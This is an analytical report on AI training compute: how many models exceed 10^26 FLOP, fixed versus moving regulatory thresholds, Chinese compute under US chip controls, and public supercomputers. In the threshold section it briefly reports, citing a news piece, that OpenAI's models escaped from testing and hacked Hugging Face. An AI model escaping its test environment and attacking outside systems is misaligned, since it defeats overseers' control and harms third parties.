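Public estimates put only four models above 10^26 FLOP with reasonable confidence: the three Epoch AI was tracking in May 2026 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a New York Times figure of nearly 10^27 FLOP for GPT-6 Astra, which the newspaper took from Epoch AI's estimates. Four is far below either forecast, but this count excludes any undisclosed models.

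Some of Anthropic's leading models since Grok 3 have stayed below the threshold. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a statement on 4 December by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish. He said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, and that some took much less.

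Anthropic's hardware had suggested otherwise. The statement makes it much less certain that Claude Mythos and Fable 5 exceeded 10^26, though its use of "most" suggests at least one Claude model did.

The table gives a rough allowance for each developer. Like Epoch AI's forecast, it counts separate training runs, so later versions built on the same pretraining run don't count again.

| Developer | Models above 10^26 FLOP | Reason |
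|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2–5 | Estimates for GPT-4.5 and GPT-6 Astra |
| xAI | 2–4 | Estimates for Grok 3 and Grok 4, and several large models in training in 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | 1–4 | No estimates, but plenty of chips and several generations of Gemini |
| Anthropic | 0–3 | Most 2026 models below the threshold |
| Meta | 0–2 | Enough chips, but no disclosed run of this size |
| All others | 0–3 | No firm evidence |
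| Total | 5–21 | |

These ranges are guesses, but even the top of the range for the total is below both median forecasts. The middle of that range, 13, is near the bottom of Kumar and Manning's interval and close to Epoch AI's conservative scenario.

The forecasts were more accurate for the largest models. Kumar and Manning expected two models above 10^27 FLOP by the end of 2026, with an interval of zero to five. GPT-6 Astra is just below that threshold, and the central hardware-based estimate for the largest run of 2026 is just above it. Developers made record runs about as large as forecast, but probably made fewer runs than forecast in the next size class down.

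Slower growth in computing power may explain part of the shortfall. Kumar and Manning applied Dean's forecast of 3.4-fold growth to AI computing as a whole, although it was for the leading company and included growth from that company's rising share of the world's chips. The world's stock of AI chips grew only 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. When Kumar and Manning gave Dean's figure more weight, their growth estimate fell to 3.7-fold and their median forecast for the end of 2026 fell from 24 models to 18.

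Developers also found cheaper ways to improve their models than larger pretraining runs, as OpenAI did with GPT-5. McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms. Epoch AI left algorithmic progress out of its forecast because it had little evidence of how that progress would affect investment.

The moving count is harder to check. The 2025 threshold is one tenth of Grok 4's compute, or 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI's estimates put that year's Grok 3, GPT-4.5 and Claude Opus 4 above it and Claude Sonnet 4 exactly on it. With Grok 4 itself and a few undisclosed models such as GPT-5, the total was perhaps 5 to 10. Kumar and Manning forecast 14, with an interval of 7 to 25, while Epoch AI's median scenario implies about 7. For 2026, the moving threshold is so close to 10^26 that both counts depend on the same undisclosed models, and they are too uncertain to test either forecast.

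### How well the methods matched earlier years

Kumar and Manning tested their method on 2020 to 2023, and all the actual counts fell within their 90% intervals. At the end of 2023, the database had four models above 10^25 FLOP, which matched the median prediction. But they had used data from the same years to build the method, and some of the intervals were very wide. For models above 10^23 FLOP by 2023, the interval was 36 to 128, and the actual number was 54.

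The same test casts doubt on whether the moving count is naturally stable. The number of models within a factor of ten of the largest was 7 in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023. The method's median estimates for those years were 12, 9, 9 and 9, so it missed most of the variation. A regulator staffed for the nine models expected in 2021 would have had 19 to supervise.

Epoch AI used a harder test, predicting model counts for years not in the data. With data up to 2022, its predictions for the number of new models in 2024 were wrong by 5 on average across the four highest thresholds. With data up to 2019, the average error was 8.5. Errors of this size matter little when the count is in the dozens, but they can be larger than the count itself at a threshold that few models have reached. The test used a simpler version of the method, which extrapolated training compute directly instead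 of calculating it from investment.

Neither test covered a period in which leading developers kept nearly all their training details secret. Such secrecy will make future forecasts harder to check.

### Which threshold regulators should use

The main argument for a fixed threshold is that a model's dangers may depend on what it can do, regardless of how many larger models exist. If a model trained with 10^26 FLOP can help someone build a biological weapon in 2026, it can still do so in 2028. Better algorithms strengthen this argument because they make new models more capable for the same compute. Epoch AI cites estimates that algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed for a given result between 1.8-fold and 5.3-fold a year. After two years, a new model trained with 10^26 FLOP would perform like one that took 3 × 10^26 to 2.8 × 10^27 FLOP with the earlier algorithms. Over the same period,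 a moving threshold would rise 25-fold if the largest training run kept growing fivefold a year, and it would exempt models more capable than those it covered at the start.

Supporters of a moving threshold can answer that nobody has yet observed the abilities of the largest models. By the time many companies can train at a given scale, researchers will have studied models of that size for years. Kumar and Manning write that the better threshold depends partly on whether risk comes from absolute compute or from closeness to the frontier.

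The practical argument for a moving threshold is that a regulator can plan for a roughly stable number of models. Under a fixed threshold, the regulator has to keep hiring, and the rules reach smaller and smaller companies. Rahman and colleagues wrote in 2024 that thresholds may have to rise to stay focused on the most advanced models. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* argues that the value of SB 53 will depend partly on whether the state keeps updating its definition of "frontier".

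Defenders of fixed thresholds can reply that governments could increase their capacity and lighten the duties for less risky models, as Kumar and Manning acknowledge. They can also reply that the number of models overstates the work of regulating them, since only 12 developers accounted for the 33 models above 10^25 FLOP in mid-2025. At the same ratio, 81 models above 10^26 FLOP would come from about 30 developers, and a revenue test like California's would exempt some of those developers from the heavier duties.

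A moving threshold is also harder for developers to follow, because it depends on the size of the largest run, which its developer usually keeps secret. If the largest run of 2026 was between 7 × 10^26 and 5 × 10^27 FLOP, one tenth of it is between 7 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^26, and a company planning a run of 2 × 10^26 can't tell whether the rules will apply. The criteria for California's yearly review of its definitions, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, favour definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify and that let a developer know before training whether the law covers it. A fixed threshold meets the first and last of these criteria much better than a moving one.

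Kumar and Manning describe a version that would avoid some of this uncertainty. A regulator could announce a threshold every three months, based on the largest model at the time, and keep it fixed until the next announcement. Developers would know the threshold, although the regulator would need confidential information about the largest training run to set it. A 100-day run would last longer than the three months, but the record can only rise, so a later threshold could only exempt a model from the rules.

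Rank is another possible criterion. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) defines a frontier model as one that was among the top ten by training compute when it was released. This definition would limit the number of models near the top at any moment, but a developer would have to know the training compute of nearly every competing run to predict whether its own model would qualify.

The closest thing in current law to a compromise between fixed and moving thresholds is a fixed threshold with a regular review. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes California's yearly review as a response to "scope creep", the gradual spread of the rules to more developers.

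Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25 FLOP, according to IT之家. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models escaped from testing and hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. McCandlish says that relying on a threshold of 10^26 FLOP alone left this incident outside regulation.

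David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, opposes a draft federal bill that uses a threshold of 10^25 FLOP and that he says Anthropic wrote. He warns that it will "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). That seems exaggerated as long as a training run of this size costs tens of millions of dollars, and limiting the bill to large developers would exempt most start-ups. But his concern is reasonable over a longer period, because Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that the number of models above 10^25 FLOP will more than double between the end of 2026 and the end of 2028.

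Anthropic's disclosure is a problem for both kinds of threshold. The fixed threshold of 10^26 FLOP exempts most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some of the most capable models in the world, and a moving threshold of 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP would too. Lowering the fixed threshold to 10^25 FLOP would probably cover more of them, but also many weaker models from other developers. McCandlish argues that regulators should also consider what a model can do and how much AI is speeding up research. A regulator could then use a low fixed threshold to choose which models to examine, and test their abilities to decide which ones get the strictest duties. It would have more models to screen, but it would not need to know the size of anyone's largest training run.

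## Chinese developers: the scale of run possible under US chip controls

The largest known Chinese training runs have stayed at around 10^25 FLOP since 2024, while the American record has grown about 26-fold. Several Chinese companies probably have enough chips for a run of 10^26 FLOP. Matching the largest American run of 2026 on Chinese chips would take about three of China's biggest data centres, running together for five to ten months.

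### What Chinese developers have trained

Epoch AI estimates that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, trained its 2024 model Doubao-pro with 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, half as much as Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, the largest known American model at the time. The gap grew to 18-fold when xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025.

DeepSeek-V3, the Chinese model that attracted the most attention, was much smaller. DeepSeek released it in December 2024, with 37 billion active parameters, and trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. At roughly six FLOP per active parameter per token, training took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a fifteenth of Gemini 1.0 Ultra's total.

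The sizes of the 2026 runs are less certain. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active. Wallstreetcn's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练* reports that Kimi K3, from the start-up Moonshot, has 2.78 trillion, 104 billion of them active, and that Moonshot did not publish the number of tokens or chips. The table assumes 15 to 40 trillion tokens for each 2026 model. It also assumes that 3–5% of the parameters are active in Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Z.ai's GLM-5.4, because the share is 3–4% in DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3.

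| Model | Developer | Pretraining (FLOP) | Largest US run at the time | Times smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | DeepSeek | 3.3 × 10^24 | 5 × 10^25 | 15 |
| Pangu Ultra, April 2025 | Huawei | 1.1 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 42 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, April 2026 | DeepSeek | 0.4–1.2 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^27 | 110–300 |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Moonshot | 0.9–2.5 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^27 | 50–140 |
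| Qwen3.8-Max, July 2026 | Alibaba | 0.6–2.9 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^27 | 45–200 |
| GLM-5.4, November 2026 | Z.ai | 0.2–0.9 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^27 | 140–650 |

The American figure for 2026 is the central estimate based on hardware. The 2026 gaps would be 2.6 times smaller if measured against Grok 4, the largest well-documented run. The table also leaves out reinforcement learning, which could double some of the Chinese totals. Neither correction would bring any of these models close to the record.

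Moonshot's likely hardware fits the estimate that Kimi K3 took 0.9–2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to train. By the run-size formula, a run of that size needs 2,700 to 7,300 H100s for 100 days. Wallstreetcn guesses that Moonshot had thousands of chips of the H100's generation and no large installation of Nvidia's newer 72-chip racks. Reaching 10^26 FLOP with a model of this size would take 160 trillion tokens.

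The table leaves out Z.ai's older models, one of which, GLM-4-Plus from 2024, might have taken more compute to train than GLM-5.4. Epoch AI used test scores to estimate its training compute at 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, but estimates made this way were too high for all three Chinese models with known compute, by a factor of 4.6 for DeepSeek-V2. Dividing the GLM-4-Plus estimate by the average error for the three gives about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP.

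Chinese developers are planning larger models. Z.ai has designed GLM-5.5 with roughly 3 trillion parameters, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Huxiu's *DeepSeek、智谱与Kimi，竞争前沿生存空间* (2026) reports that ByteDance intends to build a model with 5–10 trillion parameters. If a model of that size had the same share of active parameters as Kimi K3 and trained on 40 trillion tokens, pretraining would take 4.5–9 × 10^25 FLOP, and reinforcement learning could bring the total above 10^26.

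### The Horinger data centre

China's AI chips are spread across many owners and sites, so the national total is only an upper limit on what one developer could train. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, had sold 907,000 Ascend 910C chips and 600,000 of the older 910B by March 2026, according to *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026). Together they equal roughly 0.9 million H100e. Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the country's largest sites, has about 81,000 H100e in operation.

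Cottier and Bye estimated the site's size from satellite images. They counted the cooling units on and around each building, worked out how much heat the units could remove, and took that as the limit on the power of the computers inside. One of the campus's three zones has so little cooling that it probably houses no powerful AI chips. In the other two, they found four finished buildings with enough cooling for 286 megawatts of computing equipment. Three of the buildings appear to be running. One image seems to show water vapour above a cooling tower, and in others, coloured ghosting around the fans shows they were turning.

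The chip estimate is based on each building's power and assumes that Huawei filled the building with the models it had been selling four months earlier. That gives about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs, at 0.76 H100e each, and 8,000 910Bs. The fourth building should start by late December and bring the total to 104,000 H100e.

The 90% interval for the current figure is wide, from 36,000 to 141,000 H100e. The buildings may hold less hardware than their cooling could support. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* adjusts for this using the district's reported rack occupancy, about 76%, but that average may not fit Huawei's buildings. The site also probably serves many customers, so 81,000 H100e is more than any one of them could use.

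SpaceX's Colossus 2, the world's largest site, has roughly 1.1 million H100e of computing power, about 14 times as much as Horinger. That is more than the combined computing power of all the 910B and 910C chips that Huawei had sold by March. Huawei's computing power is also expensive. Epoch AI estimates Horinger's cost at $6.4 billion, or about $79,000 per H100e, more than twice the cost per H100e at SpaceX's Memphis sites.

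The next table shows how long a large run would take at Horinger if it used every chip. The calculation uses 16-bit arithmetic because the 910C's 8-bit mode handles only whole numbers, which suits inference better than training. Utilisation of 40% would be excellent on these chips, and 20% is probably more realistic.

| Site | 10^26 FLOP at 40% | 10^26 FLOP at 20% | 10^27 FLOP at 40% | 10^27 FLOP at 20% |
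|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horinger, 81,000 H100e | 36 days | 72 days | 361 days | 722 days |
| Horinger, low end (36,000) | 81 days | 162 days | 812 days | 1,625 days |
| Horinger, high end (141,000) | 21 days | 41 days | 207 days | 415 days |
| Horinger with the fourth building (104,000) | 28 days | 56 days | 281 days | 562 days |
| Colossus 2, about 1.1 million H100e | 3 days | 5 days | 26 days | 52 days |

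Horinger could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in one to two and a half months, or within half a year on the low estimate. A run of 10^27 FLOP would take one to two years, which is at or beyond the point where a developer would do better to wait for newer chips.

### Chinese chips and the shortage of memory

AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips beside the processor that supply it with data quickly. China makes little HBM, and US rules restrict imports. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028, as Chinese production grows. But over the same period, Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory will grow from nearly threefold to ninefold. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply in 2028, it would produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia.

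Estimates of the gap between Huawei's and Nvidia's output of computing power differ widely. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) puts Huawei's output at about one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would not bring it to half of Nvidia's, which implies a gap of more than 200-fold. Past sales fit the smaller estimate better. Nvidia had sold about 13 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, about 15 times Huawei's total at the end of March 2026.

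Chinese developers also have trouble using domestic chips for training. Epoch AI describes the chips' software as unstable and badly documented, and expects developers to prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years. DeepSeek's plans support this, since it intends to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia but use them only for inference (TechNode (2026)). Epoch AI's projection for Horinger implies about 0.49 H100e per 950DT, so DeepSeek's order would provide about 78,000 H100e, nearly as much computing power as Horinger.

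Still, training on Chinese chips is possible. Huawei trained Pangu Ultra on its own Ascend chips in 2025. Meituan, a food-delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines this claim. If those chips were as fast as the Ascend 910C, the cluster could complete 10^26 FLOP in about 11 weeks at 40% utilisation or 22 weeks at 20%.

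Z.ai has gone further in giving up Nvidia. James (2026) reports in *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* that the company has finished a one-gigawatt site for domestic chips and switched on part of it, and that it runs several clusters of 10,000 chips. The gigawatt figure is a poor guide to Z.ai's current training capacity. One cluster of 10,000 910Cs would need more than a year for 10^26 FLOP even at 40% utilisation, so Z.ai would have to combine at least four such clusters to finish in about 100 days.

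### Nvidia chips under licence

Since 15 January 2026, the US government has reviewed applications to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, rather than presuming it would refuse them, as Baker McKenzie explains. The total computing power of the exported chips may not exceed half of what the seller ships to American customers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. The buyer must also prevent military users from accessing the chips, including remotely.

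H200 exports could add more to Chinese developers' computing power than any other route. An H200 counts as one H100e, so 29,000 of them would be enough for a 10^26 run in 100 days. The software for them is mature, and many Chinese companies could afford that number. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that exports of three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Three million would also be enough for 15 simultaneous runs of 200,000 H100e each. The three million figure is a scenario, though, and it isn't clear how many chips Nvidia has delivered under the new policy.

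Some developers also seem to use Nvidia chips that no licence covers. *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, from Unemployment Labs, studied published model weights, which keep faint traces of the random numbers they started from. Those numbers depend partly on the hardware that generated them. Six models released since April 2026 by DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group match Nvidia's Blackwell generation, while earlier models from the same companies match the previous generation. Tests on physical Blackwell chips confirmed the match for Kimi K3. This is good evidence that the developers had access to some Blackwells, but it doesn't show how many they had or whether they used them for the whole run, because a single machine can generate the starting numbers. The chips could also have been in a rented data centre abroad.

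### Rented chips abroad and the rule of 19 November 2026

Greenberg Traurig notes that Chinese companies have needed a licence since 2023 to receive advanced American chips anywhere in the world, even at a foreign subsidiary. They did not need one to rent the same chips. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, from the law firm Wiley, traces this gap to 2009, when the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decided that selling computing power over a network was not an export. The Business Times mentions a report that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia.

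BIS (2026) says its new rule, which took effect on 19 November, is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around chip export limits. The rule requires a licence to export or transfer advanced chips if the seller knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation.

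An H100 scores about 15,800 on this measure, so the limit is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s. At 40% utilisation, that many could perform 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP in 100 days, slightly less than DeepSeek-V3 took, and just under 10^25 in a year. A developer could not avoid the limit by splitting a run between sites, because the rule combines the computing power of data centres that share work over a network, as they would have to for a single training run. Renting abroad without a licence would therefore no longer be a way to reach 10^26 FLOP.

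The rule may not cut off existing tenants at once, because it controls the movement of chips and many data centres already have theirs. Those that were serving Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". An operator that never intends to buy another American chip might take that risk, but few can do without new ones. The rule also adds licence requirements for chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies. The Business Times reports that Asian data centres are already looking for American clients to replace Chinese ones.

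According to The Business Times' unnamed sources, Moonshot expects to go a year or more between major releases, up from six months, if it loses all its overseas computing. If computing power alone set the pace, this would mean Moonshot gets at least half of its computing power abroad. The estimated training run for Kimi K3 would need four to ten times as many chips as the rule allows. Moonshot was short of chips even before the rule. After releasing Kimi K3 in July, the company had to stop accepting new subscribers because it lacked computing power (Shen (2026), in *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*).

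Moonshot has an interest in how Washington sees the rule, and the sources' motives are unknown, so the doubling is a rough indication at best. The new rule could also push Z.ai's release of GLM-5.5, planned for November, into 2027. But one source attributes part of that delay to American developers' measures against distillation, which are unrelated to chips.

### Several actors above 10^26, none at the frontier?

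Several Chinese actors could probably train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, though a common view is that none could reach the frontier as it advances. A run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days takes 38,000 Ascend 910Cs at 40% utilisation or 76,000 at 20%, which is 4–8% of those sold by March 2026. Huawei has that many at Horinger alone. ByteDance very likely has enough too, since Epoch AI lists it with Google, OpenAI and others as a company known to have the hardware for large-scale training. Alibaba and Tencent spent about 120 billion yuan (roughly $17 billion) on AI infrastructure in a single quarter, according to Huxiu. Meituan and Z.ai could plausibly manage such a run, depending on how many chips they can connect.

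A lack of money would not necessarily stop the start-ups either. Renting the chips for such a run costs about $175 million, which is more than MiniMax spent on all its R&D compute in the year to September 2025. But Moonshot has raised about $7.5 billion in 2026. Its president, Yutong Zhang, told the World Economic Forum that the company "didn’t have the luxury to simply scale up compute" (Fortune (2026)). Moonshot's obstacle is finding enough connected chips that it isn't already using to serve customers.

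Whether the second half is right depends on what "at the frontier" means. No published estimate puts a Chinese model above the moving threshold of 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP. But that threshold is only 30% higher than 10^26, so any developer that can reach 10^26 can reach the threshold by training a few weeks longer. Horinger would need 47 to 94 days. So for now, several Chinese companies could make a frontier run by this definition.

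Chinese developers may not be able to train above the threshold for long. Epoch AI expects Horinger to have 141,000 H100e in early 2028. By then the threshold will be about 5 × 10^26 FLOP if the record grows 2.5-fold a year, or 1.5 × 10^27 if it grows fivefold. At 40% utilisation, Horinger would need about 100 days to reach the lower figure and 300 days to reach the higher one. To stay above the threshold, a Chinese developer would need either much larger domestic sites than the one Huawei is building or a steady supply of licensed Nvidia chips.

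Matching the record would be much harder. A run of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, the central estimate of the record's size, would take Horinger 15 months at 40% utilisation. Cottier and Bye think Huawei's site at Wuhu is about as large as Horinger or slightly larger, so Huawei comes closest to being able to match the record alone. The two sites together would need about eight months at 40% utilisation, or 15 months at 20%.

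### Could the state pool its chips for one run?

China's chips are scattered among different owners, but the government could try to overcome this by ordering them to work on a single model. On paper there are enough chips, since all the 910Cs sold by March 2026 could perform 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP in 55 days at 40% utilisation, or 110 days at 20%. Finishing in 95 days, as in the American estimate, would take about 525,000 of them at 40% utilisation, or 58% of the total.

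Gathering chips from hundreds of owners would be impractical, but the government could start with the largest sites. Cottier and Bye name two other data centres of about Horinger's size, at Wuhu and Ulanqab. If the three are equal, together they could match the record in about five months at 40% utilisation or ten months at 20%.

The sites would have to exchange results throughout the run. Horinger and Ulanqab are both in Inner Mongolia, but Wuhu is more than 1,000 kilometres away. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer* describes a Chinese research network that connects 40 cities and is supposed to achieve 98% of the efficiency of a single data centre. Introl, a company that installs data-centre equipment, repeats this figure without showing that anyone has trained a large model over the network. American developers have trained models across several sites, so it is possible, but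 they had better chips and software.

A pooled run would also need one team in charge and code that works on every site's hardware, and the sites' owners would have to turn away their own users for months. That would be a serious loss in a country where Moonshot has had to refuse subscribers. There is no good public evidence that Beijing is preparing such a run.

The Chinese state could therefore probably pool enough computing power to train one model on the scale of the American record in 2026, if it were willing to disrupt the rest of the industry. Repeating this a year later would be harder. If the record grew fivefold, the same three sites would need more than two years at 40% utilisation to match it, so the state would have to pool most of the country's domestic AI chips instead.

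## Governments and public research bodies

Outside China, no government is known to own a computer that could train a model with 10^27 FLOP in less than about eleven months. A few public machines in the United States and Europe could train one with 10^26 FLOP. The Gulf states may soon host enough chips for a record training run, but American companies will use many of them, and the US government decides how many can be shipped there.

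Governments and universities once ran many of the leading AI computers. Epoch AI finds that the private sector's share of AI supercomputer capacity rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. Public capacity grew 1.8-fold a year, while private capacity grew 2.7-fold. These growth rates don't quite match the shares, since six years at those rates would have taken the private share to almost 90%. The dataset also covers only a small part of the world's capacity, but the private share has almost certainly risen.

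### Public machines already running

The TOP500, the usual ranking of supercomputers, is a poor guide to what AI models a machine could train. It ranks machines by their speed at 64-bit arithmetic, which scientific simulations need, while AI training mostly uses 16 or 8 bits. Submission is also voluntary, and most of the largest company clusters are missing.

The US Department of Energy owns El Capitan, the fastest public machine outside China. TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) lists it with 11.34 million cores, which corresponds to 45,000 of AMD's MI300A chips. Each chip is almost exactly as fast as an H100 at 16-bit and 8-bit precision, so El Capitan has about 45,000 H100e. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that it reached 16.7 × 10^18 FLOP/s on a test that uses lower-precision arithmetic. That is 38% of its 16-bit peak, so the hardware could reach 40% utilisation, though training a language model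 is harder to run efficiently than this test.

The department's newest AI machine, Lux, is much smaller. It has more than 4,000 AMD MI355X chips, or about 10,000 H100e, according to OLCF, the computing centre at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that operates it. The laboratory's director told Reuters that Lux would have three times El Capitan's AI performance, but he seems to have been comparing the two machines at different numerical precisions. At the same precision, El Capitan is more than four times as fast as Lux.

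Europe's largest public machine is JUPITER, at Jülich in Germany. Germany and the EU's supercomputing body, EuroHPC, paid for it. JUPITER has about 24,000 of Nvidia's Grace Hopper chips, each containing a processor of the same generation as the H100. Britain's Isambard-AI, at the University of Bristol, has 5,448 of the same chips.

| Machine | Main users | H100e | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
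|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan (US) | Nuclear weapons laboratories | 45,000 | 7 days | 66 days | 1.8 years |
| JUPITER (EU and Germany) | European researchers and companies | 24,000 | 12 days | 4 months | 3.3 years |
| Lux (US) | Government science programme, paying partners | 10,000 | 29 days | 9–10 months | 8 years |
| Isambard-AI (UK) | British researchers | 5,448 | 54 days | 1.5 years | 15 years |

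These times assume that a single run uses the whole machine, with 16-bit arithmetic and 40% utilisation. At 20% utilisation, they would double. In the ideal case, 8-bit training would shorten a 10^27 run on El Capitan to eleven months.

The American supercomputers El Capitan, Aurora and Frontier took the top three places in the lower-precision test, according to TOP500's *El Capitan retains 1 as JUPITER becomes Europe's first exascale system* (2025). Even if Aurora and Frontier had matched El Capitan's speed in that test, the three together would need almost eight months for 10^27 FLOP. Running one job across all of them would also be extremely awkward, because they are at three laboratories and use different chips from different makers.

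### What governments can use today

A government can't usually devote a public machine to one model for months, because other users also have a claim on it. Half of Lux's 3.5 million node-hours a year go to the Genesis Mission, a government programme to speed up science with AI. Each node has eight chips, so at 40% utilisation this half could perform about 5 × 10^25 FLOP in a year. This is enough for five training runs at the EU's threshold, or half of one at the American states' threshold.

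The other half is for paying partners, public or private, and for AMD, which helped to fund the machine. The smallest package is 175,000 node-hours over six months, enough for about 5 × 10^24 FLOP. OLCF allows partners to use their hours for jobs that occupy nearly the whole machine. A company or agency that bought two of these packages could therefore do a run of about 10^25 FLOP without owning any chips.

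JUPITER could perform 3 × 10^25 FLOP in a year using a tenth of its time. Isambard-AI could not reach 10^26 FLOP in a year even with no other users. Public bodies have so far trained models with less compute than this. In 2025, Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, which took about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. They trained it on Alps, a public machine with the same kind of chips as JUPITER.

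In an emergency, governments could take over much more computing power. The US president can use the Defense Production Act to make companies put government orders first, and American companies own most of the world's AI chips. SpaceX's Colossus 2 alone could complete 10^27 FLOP in about a month. Outside the US and China, no government could take over sites this large. Japan's largest machine in the lower-precision test belongs to the technology company SoftBank. At 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP/s, it would take just under a year to complete 10^26 FLOP.

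### Public machines on order

The U.S. Department of Energy plans to catch up by working with chip and cloud companies. The department's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* describes two machines for Argonne National Laboratory: Equinox, with 10,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, due in 2026, and Solstice, with 100,000. Solstice would have about 250,000 H100e, more than the central estimate for the largest training run of 2026, but the record will probably be higher by the time Solstice is running.

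In 2025 the European Commission planned up to five "AI gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each, and a €20 billion fund to help pay for them. If the chips were GB200s, each site would be about as large as Solstice, and all five would cost about $44 billion at the Memphis price of $35,000 per H100e. The fund would cover roughly half, and private investors, who would have to provide the rest, would expect paying customers to use many of the chips. A gigafactory is therefore likely to be a commercial data centre with some public capacity, and the EU probably could not set one aside to train a single model.

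Epoch AI's database also lists planned sites of a gigawatt or more in France, India and South Korea. The Indian and South Korean sites are private projects, while the French one involves public money from France and the UAE, with Mistral as a user. Plans like these often change or run late, so none of these sites belongs in a count of current capacity.

### The Gulf states: hosting and control

The UAE has the largest project outside the United States and China. G42, an AI company with close ties to the Abu Dhabi government, leads a consortium with American partners that is building a campus with a planned capacity of 5 GW (U.S. Department of Commerce, *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1*, 2025). The campus includes Stargate UAE, a 1 GW cluster for OpenAI. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that the first two buildings,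 with 200 MW of computing capacity, are finished and that the equipment is now being commissioned. The same developer will soon deliver a 100 MW AI data centre in Ajman, another emirate (Nagraj, *UAE–US AI Campus*, 2026).

Nobody has published how many chips are installed. If GB200s filled the 200 megawatts, there would be about 96,000 of them, or 240,000 H100e.

Saudi Arabia's effort centres on Humain, which is owned by its Public Investment Fund. Evertiq's *AMD Instinct AI infrastructure goes live in Saudi Arabia* (2026) reports that a system with AMD's MI355X chips is already serving customers, but doesn't give a chip count. Humain also plans up to 84 megawatts of Nvidia chips. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) reports that this is about 27,000 chips, with the first due in late 2026 and faster ones in 2027.

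The next table shows what these sites and the planned public machines could do once all their chips are installed. It counts all of Humain's chips as Blackwells, which understates the performance of the later ones.

| Site | H100e when full | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equinox | 25,000 | 12 days | 4 months | 3 years |
| Solstice, or one EU gigafactory | 250,000 | 1 day | 12 days | 4 months |
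| UAE campus, first 200 MW | 240,000 | 1 day | 12 days | 4 months |
| Humain's 84 MW | 68,000 | 4 days | 43 days | 14 months |
| Humain's 84 MW, without its US customer's share | 28,000 | 11 days | 3–4 months | 3 years |

The last two rows show how much prior commitments matter. Of the 84 megawatts, 50 are for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). The full 84 megawatts would be enough for a 10^26 run in six weeks, but the remaining 34 would barely be enough for one in 100 days, even if Humain served no other customers.

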